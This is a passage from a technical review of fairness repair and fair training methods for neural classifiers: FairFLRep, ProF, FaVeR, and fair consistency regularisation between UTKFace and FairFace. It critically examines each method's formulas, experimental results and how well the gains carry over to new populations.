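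SettSame complicates the fairness measures. If "man" is the positive label, a perfect classifier gives it to every man and no woman, so its SPD under the usual definition is 1, the worst possible value. EOD is undefined because no woman has the true label "man", so women have no true positive rate. Openja and colleagues report results for SPD, DI, EOD and the false positive gap in this setting without explaining how they adapted the formulas. They probably compared the model's accuracy for each group, which would fit their finding that repaired models tend to have similar accuracy for both sexes (in one case, 70% for women and 72% for men).

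In SettDiff, FairFLRep sorts people by true label and group, and by the printed definitions it uses only those whom the model classified correctly. It has one factor for each label. For the shortlisting model, the same kind of cancellation as before gives:

W₁ = share of all men who are qualified and shortlisted / share of all women who are qualified and shortlisted

W₀ = share of all men who are unqualified and rejected / share of all women who are unqualified and rejected

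These shares depend both on how many people in each group are qualified and on how the model treats them. The table compares head office with a branch where 80% of each sex is qualified and the model's true and false positive rates are the same as at head office.

| | Head office | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and shortlisted, men / women | 45% / 30% | 72% / 60% |
| W₁ | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Unqualified and rejected, men / women | 35% / 48% | 14% / 16% |
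| W₀ | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The score subtracts the term for one label from the term for the other, giving priority to the label on which the model is less accurate. That label is "unqualified" at both head office and the branch, so W₀ multiplies the positive term and W₁ the negative one. The ratio W₀ / W₁ rises from 0.49 at head office to 0.73 at the branch. FairFLRep could therefore select different weights at the branch even if the model treated qualified and unqualified people of each sex exactly as it does at head office. In SettSame, by contrast, the factors depend only on error rates.

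### Searching for new values

FairFLRep searches for new values for the selected weights with particle swarm optimisation, which moves many candidate solutions at once. Each candidate, or particle, is a full list of these values. FairFLRep uses 100 particles and moves them for up to 100 rounds, called generations. It stops early if the best result has not improved for ten generations.

In each generation, a particle moves partly towards the best list of values it has found so far and partly towards the best list that any particle has found. *Arachne* gives the rule, which FairFLRep follows with the same settings:

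new velocity = χ × [old velocity + r₁ × (own best − position) + r₂ × (swarm's best − position)]

new position = position + new velocity

The numbers r₁ and r₂ are random, and χ is a constant that keeps the particles from flying too far.

The starting values come from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the existing weights in the layer. A starting value is therefore typical of the layer but may be far from the original value of the weight it replaces, although Openja and colleagues describe the search as starting close to the original values. For example, if the layer's weights average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 95% of the starting values for a selected weight of 0.30 will lie between −0.10 and 0.10. Selected weights may often be unusually large, since forward impact grows with the size of the weight. The search may therefore begin by shrinking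 influential weights to an ordinary size, which would be a milder version of what NeuFair does when it switches neurons off.

The largest difference from Arachne lies in how the search judges a candidate. Arachne adds together one term for the mistakes it is trying to correct and one for the decisions it is trying to preserve:

fitness = (mistakes corrected + 1) / (loss on the mistakes + 1) + (correct decisions kept + 1) / (loss on the correct decisions + 1)

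A higher value is better, and the formula does not use the groups. FairFLRep instead minimises the engineer's chosen fairness measure, calculated on the repair data. For each candidate, it also checks which group is now worse off, because changing the weights can make a different group the disadvantaged one. This calculation does not include accuracy.

In the ten-person example, the two aims can lead to different choices. If a candidate corrects one mistake about a woman and one about a man, accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, which improves its fitness score in Arachne. But the error rates are now 40% and 0%, so they are still 40 percentage points apart. If another candidate causes two new mistakes about men, both error rates are 60% and the gap is 0. FairFLRep would rank this candidate higher even though accuracy has fallen to 40%. In SettDiff, a model that accepts everybody also has a gap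 of 0 on all the measures. Openja and colleagues acknowledge that a repair can spoil correct decisions, and they measure how much accuracy falls afterwards.

On the image datasets, FairFLRep typically found its best solution within 12 generations, whereas Arachne often needed 50 or more. Twelve generations of 100 particles still produce about 1,200 candidate models, all evaluated on the same repair data. As with NeuFair, some of the best candidate's improvement will probably disappear on new examples. Openja and colleagues report only test results, so the size of this loss is unknown for FairFLRep. Ma and colleagues argue that existing fairness repairs that rely on data often fail to generalise to unseen examples.

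### The experiments

Openja and colleagues tested FairFLRep on four datasets of face photographs (UTKFace, FairFace, LFW and CelebA) and four of tabular records (Adult, COMPAS, the medical expenditure survey MEPS, and Student, which contains the results of Portuguese secondary-school pupils). They used two image networks for the photographs, VGG16 from 2014 and the much smaller LeNet-5 from 1998, and a small convolutional network for the tabular records.

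| Setting | Data | What the model predicts | Sensitive attribute | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SettSame | All four image datasets, two networks each | Gender | Gender | 8 |
| SettDiff | UTKFace, FairFace and CelebA, two networks each | Gender | Race, or age for CelebA | 6 |
| SettDiff | All four tabular datasets, one network each | Income, reoffending, use of medical care or exam result | Gender; also race, except for Student | 7 |

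The FairFLRep study ran each of the 21 experiments 30 times and repeated the repair for each of four fairness measures, giving 84 comparisons with most of the rival methods.

Three of the rivals differ from FairFLRep in one or both of its steps. Arachne uses its own localisation and accuracy-based search, though Openja and colleagues gave it only mistakes about the worse-off group. FairArachne combines Arachne's localisation with FairFLRep's search. FairMOON also uses FairFLRep's search, but takes its localisation from MOON, a method for choosing test inputs. This localisation compares how neurons activate on mistakes and on correct decisions, and selects the most suspicious 15% of neurons. The fourth rival, LIMI, appears only in the tabular tests, and retrains the model with artificial examples of discrimination that it generates.

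FairFLRep "wins" a comparison if its 30 scores are significantly better than the rival's in a statistical test and the difference is at least small on a standard scale. That scale measures how often a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of the other, so it reflects how consistently one method is better more than how much better it is. If one method always ended with a gap of 0.050 and the other with 0.051, the first would have a large win. The repeated runs account for randomness in the search but not in how the data is split.

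### Results against the other methods

The table gives FairFLRep's wins, ties and losses, counted from the individual results because some of the totals Openja and colleagues printed are wrong. For example, they printed 15 fairness wins for FairMOON in SettSame, but the individual results contain 21.

| Setting | Rival | Fairness: win / tie / loss | Accuracy: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SettSame, images | Arachne | 29 / 0 / 3 | 10 / 3 / 19 |
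| SettSame, images | FairArachne | 7 / 23 / 2 | 4 / 26 / 2 |
| SettSame, images | FairMOON | 21 / 7 / 4 | 7 / 7 / 18 |
| SettDiff, images | Arachne | 23 / 1 / 0 | 10 / 3 / 11 |
| SettDiff, images | FairArachne | 11 / 11 / 2 | 12 / 8 / 4 |
| SettDiff, images | FairMOON | 15 / 5 / 4 | 10 / 6 / 8 |
| SettDiff, tabular | Arachne | 26 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 12 / 16 |
| SettDiff, tabular | FairArachne | 18 / 9 / 1 | 6 / 12 / 10 |
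| SettDiff, tabular | FairMOON | 17 / 9 / 2 | 4 / 10 / 14 |
| SettDiff, tabular | LIMI | 23 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 22 |

FairFLRep beat Arachne on fairness in 78 of 84 comparisons, which is not surprising because only FairFLRep searches for a smaller gap. Beating Arachne also does not prove that FairFLRep improved on the original model, since Arachne sometimes left the model less fair than before. Testing that requires comparing FairFLRep with the unrepaired models, which Openja and colleagues do in charts but not in their statistical tests. They report that FairFLRep reduced the gap across most datasets and measures. All three of its losses to Arachne came on CelebA, where they describe the original models as already relatively fair.

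The fairness gains usually came with lower accuracy. Arachne's repaired models were more accurate than FairFLRep's in 46 of the 84 comparisons and less accurate in 20. On the tabular data, FairFLRep was never more accurate than Arachne or LIMI. These counts leave out the size of the differences, so they don't show how many correct decisions a company would lose by choosing FairFLRep.

FairArachne is the most informative comparison because it uses the same search as FairFLRep and differs only in how it chooses the weights. In SettSame, the two methods tied in 23 of 32 comparisons, including all 16 with VGG16. In SettDiff, 8 of FairFLRep's 11 wins on images came from CelebA, where FairArachne made the models less fair than they were before the repair. On race, which Openja and colleagues tested with UTKFace and FairFace, FairFLRep had 3 wins, 11 ties and 2 losses. The tabular results favour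 FairFLRep more clearly, with 18 wins in 28 comparisons, 8 of them on MEPS.

Choosing the weights with fairness in mind helped on some datasets and made little difference on others. The similar results may arise because the search can equalise the groups from several different lists of weights, which would fit the work on language models in which edits at random locations could succeed. The two methods may also select many of the same weights, because both use gradient loss and forward impact in the last layer. Openja and colleagues do not report how far the lists overlap, and they did not test randomly chosen weights or a change of data, both of which the crossed design requires.

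Even on fresh examples from the same dataset, aiming at a measure was not always the best way to improve it. On images in SettDiff, repairs aimed at EOD produced a smaller SPD than repairs aimed at SPD in three of six comparisons and tied in the other three. One would expect repairs aimed at SPD to produce a smaller SPD, since they had the advantage on the repair data. Overfitting or a search that stopped too soon could explain why they didn't. On tabular data, repairs aimed at EOD did worse on SPD in four of seven comparisons and tied in three. Choosing EOD because it worked well on images could therefore lead to a worse SPD on tabular data.

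The best layer to repair also varied. Openja and colleagues compared their usual repair of the last layer with a repair of an intermediate layer. Repairing the last layer was generally as good or better for fairness, but repairing the intermediate layer occasionally did better on MEPS and COMPAS. They suggest that when a dataset has many features, the network may spread the bias over several layers. This would fit MEPS, which has 40 features, but not COMPAS, which has only 6.

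### Repair under domain shift

Openja and colleagues recommend repair as a promising and efficient way to handle "domain shifts", another term for distribution shifts. They argue that an engineer could adjust only the weights related to fairness as the population changes, instead of retraining the whole model, and consider this practical where computing power or access to data from the new population is limited. They also describe FairFLRep as generalising to "domain-shifted scenarios", with image datasets as their example. When Arachne and FairArachne increased some gaps on COMPAS and MEPS, Openja and colleagues took this as a sign that these methods could degrade fairness under distribution shifts.

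None of the experiments included such a shift. For each dataset, Openja and colleagues trained a model, repaired it and tested it on held-out examples from that dataset. A shift therefore cannot explain why Arachne and FairArachne increased the gaps on COMPAS and MEPS. The variety of datasets is still useful evidence that the procedure can work on faces, criminal records and medical spending when it starts afresh on each one, but it doesn't show that weights chosen for one population will suit another.

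The recommendation amounts to making a new repair after the population has changed, which is more plausible than expecting the old repair to keep working. FairFLRep took between 50 seconds and just over seven minutes on average, so a branch could easily repeat the repair. But the branch would be repairing a model trained on head office's applicants, whereas every model in these experiments was trained and repaired on the same dataset.

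Limited access to local data would also be a problem. Suppose a branch has labelled records for 100 women and 100 men, and the model misclassifies 15 of the women and 5 of the men. W_neg is 3, but misclassifying one more man would reduce it to 2.5. The search would evaluate about 1,200 candidates on these same 200 people.

Openja and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not generalise to other datasets or models. They could have tested this directly with data they already had, by making a repair on either UTKFace or FairFace and testing it on the other, since both datasets label faces by gender and race.

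## How ProF's repairs do beyond the inputs they were made on

FairFLRep evaluates each change by a gap between groups in the repair data, so it guarantees nothing about people outside those data. ProF, from Ma and colleagues, comes with a proof that the repaired model treats people consistently if they closely resemble one of the repair examples. This proof holds wherever a company uses the model, but only testing can show how the repair affects everyone else.

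### Individual discriminatory instances

ProF aims for individual fairness. A person is an individual discriminatory instance (IDI) if changing only a sensitive attribute would change the model's decision about them. For example, a woman is an IDI if the shortlisting model accepts her but would reject a man with the same experience, qualifications and test score.

S(x) is the set of inputs similar to x, meaning those that differ from x only in a sensitive attribute. x is an IDI if the model gives any member of S(x) a different decision than it gives x. A looser version also lets another attribute vary slightly, such as weekly working hours by up to one hour.

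If the sensitive attribute is sex, with two recorded values, each person has only one alternative to check. Age has dozens of values, and age combined with race has many more. Many repair methods collect pairs of similar inputs that receive different decisions, and adjust the model until both inputs in each pair receive the same decision. They don't check the other alternatives for the same person.

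A small network from Ma and colleagues can illustrate the problem. Think of its first input, x₁, as age on a scale from 0 to 8, and its second, x₂, as a test score:

h₁ = max(x₁ + 6x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(x₁ − 6x₂, 0)

y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

The network accepts an applicant if y is at least 0. For an applicant with a test score of 0, y is 0.2 at age 4, −0.2 at age 6 and −0.6 at age 8. Suppose a repair samples only ages 4 and 6. Changing both weights in the last line from −0.1 to −1/12 (about −0.083) raises y at age 6 to 0, so the network now accepts the applicant at both ages. But y at age 8 is still −0.33, so the network still rejects the applicant at that age.

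### Bounds over everyone similar

ProF instead calculates limits on the network's output across all of S(x). It uses interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of each input and works out the range of each neuron, layer by layer.

In the example, Ma and colleagues let x₁ vary from 0 to 8 and x₂ from −1 to 1. Both x₁ + 6x₂ and x₁ − 6x₂ then lie between −6 and 14. The network replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 14, and y lies between −1.8 and 1. This range includes both acceptance and rejection.

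The range is wider than necessary. The neuron h₁ reaches 14 only when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 1, and h₂ is then just 2. The lowest value y can take is −0.6. A proof can still rely on interval bounds because they include every value that can occur, though they may also include some that cannot.

ProF's first step narrows these ranges by adjusting every layer except the last. For each repair input, it adds up the widths of the ranges that reach the last layer and divides the total by its original value. If both ranges in the example shrank from 14 to 7, the ratio would be 14/28 = 0.5. ProF trains for 200 rounds to reduce both the average of these ratios and the prediction error on a small set of labelled training examples.

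Narrower ranges make unfair decisions less likely but don't rule them out. The second step therefore looks for the smallest change to the last layer that guarantees the same decision throughout each set. For every repair input, either the lowest possible y must be at least 0 or the highest must be below 0. A standard solver can handle this as a mixed-integer linear program, in which all the conditions are linear and some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each repair input has one whole-number unknown, which indicates whether its set is accepted or rejected.

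To avoid larger changes than necessary, ProF replaces the separate ranges with symbolic bounds, which track how the neurons depend on the same inputs. In the example these are h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2 and h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2. Adding the two cancels x₂, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1.4 × 8 + 8.4 = 19.6, compared with 28 under the separate ranges. The unknown weight changes also multiply the unknown neuron values, which a linear solver can't handle, so Ma and colleagues use linear-programming duality to replace the search for the lowest y with an equivalent problem that doesn't contain the neuron values.

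The table shows the smallest repair of the example's last layer under each set of bounds, without the first step. Ma and colleagues give the repair in the first row, and the other two follow from their formulas.

| What the repair has to cover | Largest h₁ + h₂ | New value of each weight | Total change in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | 28 | −0.036 | 0.129 |
| Symbolic bounds | 19.6 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
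| Only values that can occur | 16 | −0.063 | 0.075 |

All three repairs accept everyone in the set. Rejecting everyone would also satisfy the conditions, but that would require lowering the constant in the formula for y from 1 to below 0, a much larger change. The solver doesn't check which decision is correct.

The new weights also apply to people outside the set. For example, the original network rejects an applicant with a test score of 3 at every age, because y is never above −0.8. With the weights from the second row, the network accepts this applicant at age 0 (y = 0.08) and rejects them at age 8 (y = −0.33), so the repair has created a new IDI.

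### How Ma and colleagues tested it

Ma and colleagues created nine repair tasks from four datasets (Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing), using sex, race or age as the sensitive attribute. For each task, they chose 100 repair inputs at random. On average, about nine of the 100 were IDIs before the repair, and on the bank data only one was.

They compared ProF with three other methods:

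- FLIP continues training on records with the sensitive attribute changed and the true label kept.
- CARE, the method from *Causality-based Neural Network Repair*, estimates which neurons cause the unfairness and adjusts them with particle swarm optimisation, as FairFLRep does. In its own tests it changed at most 10% of a network's neurons and improved fairness by 61.9% on average.
- GRFT, published in 2025, trains the model to give similar outputs to the two members of each discriminatory pair.

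Ma and colleagues discuss NeuFair, RUNNER and IDNN but do not run them. IDNN isolates the neurons it identifies as biased. In *RUNNER* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues estimate how much each neuron contributes to the gap between groups, then retrain the model so that the neurons that contribute most respond similarly to both groups. They repeat the diagnosis after each retraining because the new weights can make other neurons unfair. RUNNER and NeuFair aim to reduce gaps between groups, which a count of IDIs would not have measured.

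Ma and colleagues counted IDIs among the 100 repair inputs, in the full dataset, and among 100,000 random combinations of attribute values, which stand for the whole input space. The table gives the average share of IDIs over the nine tasks.

| Where measured | Before repair | FLIP | CARE | GRFT | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair inputs | 9.22% | 3.56% | 3.33% | 2.78% | 0% |
| Full dataset | 10.56% | 4.13% | 4.54% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
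| Random inputs | 4.79% | 1.90% | 3.49% | 1.31% | 0.33% |

ProF reduced the average by 95.93% on the full datasets and 93.16% on the random inputs. The best competing method, GRFT, reduced it by 71.44% and 72.67%. The full datasets include the repair inputs, but this matters little except on German Credit, where the repair inputs make up a tenth of the records.

### How far the improvement spread

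These averages depend heavily on the COMPAS task for age, where 44.86% of people were IDIs before repair. That is nearly half of the total across all nine tasks, and GRFT did badly there. Averaging each task's percentage reduction instead gives 89% for ProF and 78% for GRFT on the full datasets, so ProF leads by 11 percentage points rather than 24. On the random inputs, the same calculation gives 88% and 60%, a larger lead for ProF than in the published averages.

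Of the tests in these experiments, the one on random inputs is closest to a test in a different setting, because the repaired model stays the same while the inputs change. For race on Adult, GRFT removed 85% of the IDIs in the dataset but only 9% of those among random inputs. ProF removed 64% in the dataset and 43% among random inputs. GRFT was therefore the better repair for the people in Adult, but much less of its improvement carried over to random inputs.

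However, random inputs can include combinations that hardly anyone in a real population has, such as being 17 and having a doctorate, and unfair decisions about such people would do little harm. A real branch would probably differ less from head office than random inputs do. Ma and colleagues did not apply a repair made on one dataset to another.

ProF also did well on harder versions of the task. When two sensitive attributes could change at once, it reduced IDIs by 93% on the full datasets and 90% on random inputs. Under the looser definition of similarity, it reduced them by 92% on both.

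The proof covers only the sets around the 100 repair inputs, so it can't explain these results. The first step probably accounts for much of the wider improvement, because it weakens the influence of the sensitive attribute before it reaches the last layer. But Ma and colleagues did not count IDIs after the first step alone. They did test a simpler second step that uses the separate ranges, but it needed larger changes and left the models less accurate.

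### The cost in accuracy

ProF lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points on average, compared with 1.81 for FLIP, 2.37 for CARE and 3.32 for GRFT. The reduction in IDIs varied widely. For age on COMPAS, ProF reduced the share of IDIs from 45% to 0.5% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. For race on Adult, it reduced the share from 4.2% to 1.5% and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, so the wrong decisions it added slightly outnumbered the IDIs it removed.

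The German Credit results look suspicious. ProF's repaired models for sex and for age both had an accuracy of 69.67% and no IDIs, either in the dataset or among the random inputs. About 70% of the people in German Credit have the label "good credit", so a model that approved everybody would produce almost exactly these results. That doesn't prove that the repaired models approve everybody, but Ma and colleagues do not report how many people the models reject. A model that approves everybody has no IDIs in any population, so its repair would look perfectly transferable even though the model is useless.

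The solver's conditions do not prevent this outcome. Setting all the weights in the last layer to 0 always satisfies them, because everyone then receives the same score. ProF makes such a solution less likely by searching for the smallest change and by including an accuracy term in its first step.

### Targeted searches for discrimination

A random sample can miss IDIs that are rare or concentrated in one region. Ma and colleagues therefore also used four tools that search for them: ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and GRFT's test generator. ADF and EIDIG use gradients to find inputs near the boundary between acceptance and rejection, where a change in a sensitive attribute is more likely to alter the decision.

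On average, the four tools found 94%, 88%, 95% and 84% fewer IDIs after ProF's repair than before it. After GRFT's repair, they found 37%, 42%, 63% and 50% fewer. Some repairs led to more IDIs being found. After FLIP's repair for sex on German Credit, NeuronFair found almost six times as many as in the original model.

ProF's weakest result was again for race on Adult. After the repair, NeuronFair found 91% fewer IDIs, but GRFT's generator found only 26% fewer. A company that ran only NeuronFair would have concluded that the repair had almost solved the problem.

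### What the guarantee covers at a branch

ProF's guarantee covers the network's output for particular inputs, so it holds however common those inputs are. If head office repairs the shortlisting model with 100 applications, anyone whose application matches one of them in everything but the sensitive attribute will get the same decision as the original applicant, at any branch and in any year.

The share of people the guarantee protects depends on the population. It might cover the 8% of head office's applicants who match one of the 100 applications, but only 1% of the branch's. Everyone else relies on the wider improvement, which Ma and colleagues measured but did not prove.

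The amount of unfairness to repair also changes with the population. Before any repair, 45% of the people in COMPAS were IDIs for age, compared with 11% of the random inputs. On the bank data, the share was higher among random inputs, at 6.7% compared with 1.1% in the dataset.

A branch can measure this without knowing which applicants are qualified. It only has to run each application through the model again with the sensitive attribute changed. Doing this with both the original and the repaired model gives the two target scores, T₀ and T₁, which here measure the share of IDIs instead of a group gap.

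Even a model with no IDIs can have a large group gap. Suppose the shortlisting model rejects everyone who has had a career break and accepts everyone else. Changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision. If 10% of the men and 40% of the women at head office have had a career break, the model accepts 90% of the men and 60% of the women, an SPD of 0.30. At a branch where nobody has had one, the SPD is 0. The model has no IDIs in either place, so ProF would have nothing to repair.

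### FaVeR and counterexamples from the whole input space

A guarantee for every possible applicant would remove the dependence on 100 repair inputs. Some verification tools can already check for such a guarantee. *FairQuant* (2024), for example, calculates the percentage of the input space it can certify as fair or show to be unfair. Ma and colleagues took some of their networks from that work but estimated unfairness across the input space by random sampling.

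*Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* (Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) builds verification into the repair. Its method, FaVeR, searches all permitted inputs for a counterexample, a pair of similar inputs that receive different decisions. One solver proposes which neurons are active, and another checks whether any real pair of inputs fits that proposal. If the solvers exhaust every possibility without finding a pair, this proves that none exists.

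When FaVeR finds a counterexample, it compares each neuron's activation on the two inputs and selects the neurons whose difference is at least halfway between the smallest and largest differences. For example, in Ma and colleagues' small network, the two inputs could be ages 4 and 8, both with a test score of 0. The values of h₁ and h₂ each differ by 4 and the output differs by 0.8, so the threshold is 2.4 and FaVeR would select h₁ and h₂.

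FaVeR then changes the weights leading into the selected neurons, starting from the last layer, and reverses any change that reduces accuracy too much. It then runs the verifier again. As Fayyazi and colleagues explain, it stops when the network is fair or no neurons are left to adapt, so it could in principle stop with an unfair network. The guarantee therefore comes from the final verification, not from the weight changes. On the bank data, choosing neurons at random typically made the repair slower, which suggests that where the changes are made affects the speed of this method more than whether it can succeed.

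Fayyazi and colleagues tested 26 networks with between 10 and 900 neurons. The verifier found three fair before any repair and found no counterexample in the other 23 after repair. Accuracy in those 23 fell by about 1.3 percentage points on average and by 2.3 at most. For a new branch, this guarantee is much broader than ProF's because it covers every applicant whose details fall within the ranges the verifier searched. The guarantee still doesn't limit gaps between groups, and nobody appears to have compared the two methods on the same networks.

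FaVeR's German Credit results, like ProF's results, raise the suspicion that the repaired networks give nearly everyone the more common label, which would produce matching accuracies. All four networks that FaVeR repaired on German Credit ended with an accuracy of exactly 69.33%, although they had started with different accuracies. An older provable method that Fayyazi and colleagues ran for comparison also averaged 69.33%. On the bank data, four of the five repaired networks ended at 86.88%.

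A second measure in the same experiments is harder to reconcile with the guarantee. Fayyazi and colleagues also drew random pairs of similar inputs and counted how often the decisions differed. For one repaired Adult network, decisions still differed in 5.31% of pairs, down from 7.33% before the repair. For another, which the verifier had found fair without any repair, they differed in 1.67%. The guarantee and these results can both be right if the random pairs were less alike than the pairs the verifier checked, but Fayyazi and colleagues do not explain the difference. A company relying on the guarantee would need to know which applicants the verifier treats as similar.

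## Face classifiers moved from UTKFace to FairFace

In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, An, Ding and colleagues (2022) trained gender classifiers on UTKFace and tested them on FairFace. Both datasets contain real face photographs, whereas Ma and colleagues tested ProF on random inputs. Openja and colleagues later used both datasets, but only separately.

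An and colleagues used fair training, penalizing unfairness while training the whole network, rather than finding and repairing particular weights. Their results show whether a gain in fairness from this kind of training carries over to another dataset, but a repair that changes only a few weights might do better or worse.

### Fair training on UTKFace alone

UTKFace's images come from the web and two older collections, one of them of celebrities. FairFace's come from Flickr, Twitter, newspapers and the web. An and colleagues trained VGG16 on 8,565 UTKFace images to predict gender, and compared its errors on white and Black people. They tested it on 3,672 other images from UTKFace and 3,078 from FairFace.

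An and colleagues mainly measured the fairness gap with AOD, the average of the two error-rate gaps. A model that gives everybody the same label would have an AOD of 0, so they also calculated the variance in accuracy across white men, Black men, white women and Black women. They give no unit for the variance, so only its relative size is informative.

They tried two existing fair-training methods. LAFTR is a form of adversarial debiasing in which a second network is trained to predict race from the classifier's internal representation of a face. CFair uses two such networks, one for each gender. The table gives averages over five runs.

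| Training | UTKFace accuracy | UTKFace AOD | FairFace accuracy | FairFace AOD | Variance, UTKFace / FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.9% | 4.81% | 74.5% | 9.90% | 2.30 / 5.79 |
| LAFTR | 93.2% | 2.44% | 74.4% | 9.79% | 1.19 / 6.92 |
| CFair | 92.5% | 4.75% | 73.5% | 7.26% | 1.76 / 7.51 |

LAFTR reduced the gap by 2.37 percentage points on UTKFace but by only 0.11 on FairFace, so about 5% of the improvement carried over. The 0.11-point reduction is well within the variation between runs. When fairness is measured by the variance in accuracy, LAFTR made the model fairer on UTKFace but less fair on FairFace.

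CFair barely changed the AOD on UTKFace but reduced it by 2.64 points on FairFace. Its share kept would be 4,400%, which is meaningless because the reduction on UTKFace was so close to zero. Someone who chose between CFair and LAFTR by their AOD on UTKFace would have picked LAFTR, which had the larger AOD on FairFace.

The size of the gap doesn't show which people the model gets wrong. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025), a classifier trained on UTKFace recognised 83% of white women as women but only 55% of Black women. It recognised 92.5% of Black men as men, so it tended to label Black faces as male. A classifier trained on FairFace was correct for 79% of white women, 65% of Black women and 76% of Black men. A correction that suits one of these classifiers could be too strong or too weak for the other.

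### Three kinds of shift

An and colleagues explain the failure through nuisance factors, meaning anything that affects an image but is neither the label nor the sensitive attribute, such as lighting or the type of camera. They distinguish three kinds of shift:

- In a subpopulation shift, the source and target contain the same kinds of image in different proportions.
- In a domain shift, the target contains values of a nuisance factor that never occur in the source, such as images from a new type of camera.
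- In a hybrid shift, both happen at once.

Their "domain shift" is narrower than Openja and colleagues' use of the term.

A change in the mix of photographs can create a gap even if the model stays the same. Suppose a classifier's true positive rate is 20 points higher for white women than for Black women in dim photographs, and 20 points lower in bright ones. If the source has equal numbers of dim and bright photographs, the differences cancel and the overall gap is 0. If 90% of the target's photographs are dim, the gap is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 points.

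An and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the model treats the groups equally within every kind of photograph, because any weighted average of zero gaps is zero. But the proof assumes that the nuisance factor is independent of gender and race. Suppose the model recognises 90% of women in bright photographs and 60% in dim ones, regardless of race. If 90% of the white women but only 10% of the Black women have bright photographs, the true positive rate is 87% for white women and 63% for Black women. That is a gap of 24 points, even though the model treats both groups equally under the same lighting.

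The proof also covers only the kinds of photograph in the source data. A model can be perfectly fair on all of these and still have a gap of any size on images from a camera not represented in that data.

To test each kind of shift separately, An and colleagues used 3dshapes, a set of 480,000 computer-generated images of objects. They used a small network to distinguish cubes from cylinders. The sensitive attribute was colour (red or yellow), and the nuisance factor was size.

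| Shift | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation (size) | The three smallest of eight sizes make up 69% of images | The same three sizes make up 19% |
| Subpopulation (colour and shape) | 80% of red objects have one shape, 80% of yellow objects the other | The pattern is the reverse |
| Domain | Only the two smallest sizes | All eight sizes in equal numbers |
| Hybrid | Only the two smallest sizes, with the first colour pattern | All eight sizes, with the reverse pattern |

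A model trained with LAFTR on only the source data stayed accurate and fair under both subpopulation shifts but did badly under the domain and hybrid shifts. This distinction is useful because a company can often check whether its new data contain something its old data lacked, even before it has true labels.

Real datasets rarely fit one category of shift. UTKFace and FairFace differ in the sources of their photographs and the proportions of the groups, and nobody has listed every other nuisance factor that differs. LAFTR's result on FairFace looks more like its results under the domain and hybrid shifts.

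### Keeping predictions stable in every group

The method An and colleagues propose also trains on images from the target dataset, FairFace, with race labels but no gender labels. A company using this method would need to know the race of the people in its new data, but not the correct decision about them.

The program trains the network on the labelled UTKFace images, with LAFTR's or CFair's penalty. The current version of the network, called the teacher, also predicts the gender of people in images from both collections, and the program keeps only the images with high-confidence predictions. It then alters each of these images, for instance by rotating it or changing its brightness, and trains the network to give the altered image the label the teacher predicted. After each pass through the data, the newly trained network becomes the next teacher. An and colleagues based this form of self-training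 on an existing method called FixMatch.

Ordinary FixMatch ignores groups. If the teacher is confident about many white men and few Black women, white men have much more influence on the training. An and colleagues added fair consistency regularisation, which calculates the loss separately for each combination of race and guessed gender, then weights each group by the inverse of its number of confident guesses. If the four groups have 800, 400, 400 and 200 confident guesses, their weights are 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9.

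The table compares results on FairFace. DANN is an older method that trains the network so that its internal representation doesn't reveal which dataset an image came from.

| Training | Accuracy | AOD | Variance in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.5% | 9.90% | 5.79 |
| CFair with DANN | 74.6% | 5.26% | 6.23 |
| LAFTR with ordinary FixMatch | 83.9% | 9.32% | 8.21 |
| LAFTR with fair consistency | 85.5% | 5.70% | 2.82 |
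| CFair with fair consistency | 84.5% | 5.43% | 2.88 |

Ordinary self-training raised accuracy by more than 9 points but hardly changed the AOD. Fair consistency reduced the AOD as well, but at 5.70% and 5.43% it was still above the plain model's 4.81% on UTKFace. The model with LAFTR and fair consistency had 96.1% accuracy and a 2.59% AOD on UTKFace, so the adaptation did not undo the fair training there.

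CFair with DANN had the smallest AOD on FairFace, but it was about 10 points less accurate than the two models with fair consistency. The clearest advantages of those two models are therefore their accuracy and the low variance between the four groups. The variance also includes differences between men and women of the same race, so part of its fall may be unrelated to race.

### How much the FairFace images helped

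An and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without FairFace images in the self-training step, the version with LAFTR still had an AOD of 5.85%, compared with 5.70% for the full method. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.4%, and the variance rose from 2.82 to 6.80. Most of the improvement in AOD therefore came from training on altered UTKFace images, which a company could do before it had any data from the new population. The FairFace images mainly helped even out accuracy across the four groups.

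Removing the UTKFace images from the self-training step raised the AOD to 8.18%. Giving all four groups equal, fixed weights raised it to 7.68%. When An and colleagues kept the original fair model as the teacher throughout, accuracy was only 79.1%, probably because that teacher made many mistakes on FairFace.

An and colleagues chose the final models in a way that makes these results look better than a company could expect. Training produces many versions of a network, and for the methods that used target images, they kept the one with the best accuracy minus AOD on labelled FairFace images. For plain training and LAFTR alone, they chose by performance on UTKFace. Choosing on labelled FairFace images gives the adapted models an advantage over the others, and a company with no labelled target data could not do it.

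A second experiment used 5,000 labelled UTKFace images and 52,865 FairFace images without gender labels, and compared white people with everyone else. The plain model's AOD on FairFace was 6.09%. With fair consistency, it was 6.99% for LAFTR and 7.34% for CFair, so the gap was slightly larger than with no fairness fix. The method outperformed the others on accuracy, which rose from 73.5% to almost 85%, and on variance, but not on AOD, although An and colleagues describe it as outperforming all the others in this experiment. They changed both the amount of data and the groups, so the cause of the weaker result is unclear.

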